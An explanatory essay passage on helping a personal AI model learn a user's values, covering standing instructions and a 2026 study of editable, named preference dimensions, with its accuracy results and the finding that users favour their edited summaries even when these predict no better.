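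Standing instructions can cover some of what caution misses. Ruth might tell her assistant never to sell anything of her parents' without asking. This takes her a few seconds, and it covers the cookbook if the assistant knows whose it was. It is easier to write than an advance directive about medical treatment because she doesn't have to decide in advance whether she would ever sell. She could start with her protected values, the things she says she would never trade. People drop some of these refusals under questioning, so a list of them is a much better guide to when the assistant should ask than to what the person would choose. But Ruth can only write instructions for situations that occur to her.

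She could also correct the model directly, if it described her preferences in words. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a system that allows this. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for moral dilemmas. The system finds a direction in the embeddings that matches each dimension. After each choice, it shows the person three preferences it might infer from that choice, which they can edit.

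Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised held-out accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much editing further changed accuracy.

| Type of edit | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inferred preference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
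| Re-rate each preference on a five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the changes except the −0.7 were statistically significant. Editing helped most when the model had seen few choices, which suits a new assistant. However, in every condition, participants preferred the summaries based on their edits, including the condition where editing didn't improve predictions. If Ruth approves of a description of her values, that is weak evidence that it will predict what she does.

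Editing also doesn't let people add a value that the system never shows. The dimensions were fixed in advance, and participants could only change their scores on them. The system displays the dimensions on which the two options differ most, so Ruth would never get to correct one that plays no part in her everyday choices. A developer could add a blank field where users write what the list leaves out, since a written request can reveal values that a handful of ratings miss. Ruth might mention her parents' things, and the assistant could then treat how much they matter to her as unknown and ask when they come up.
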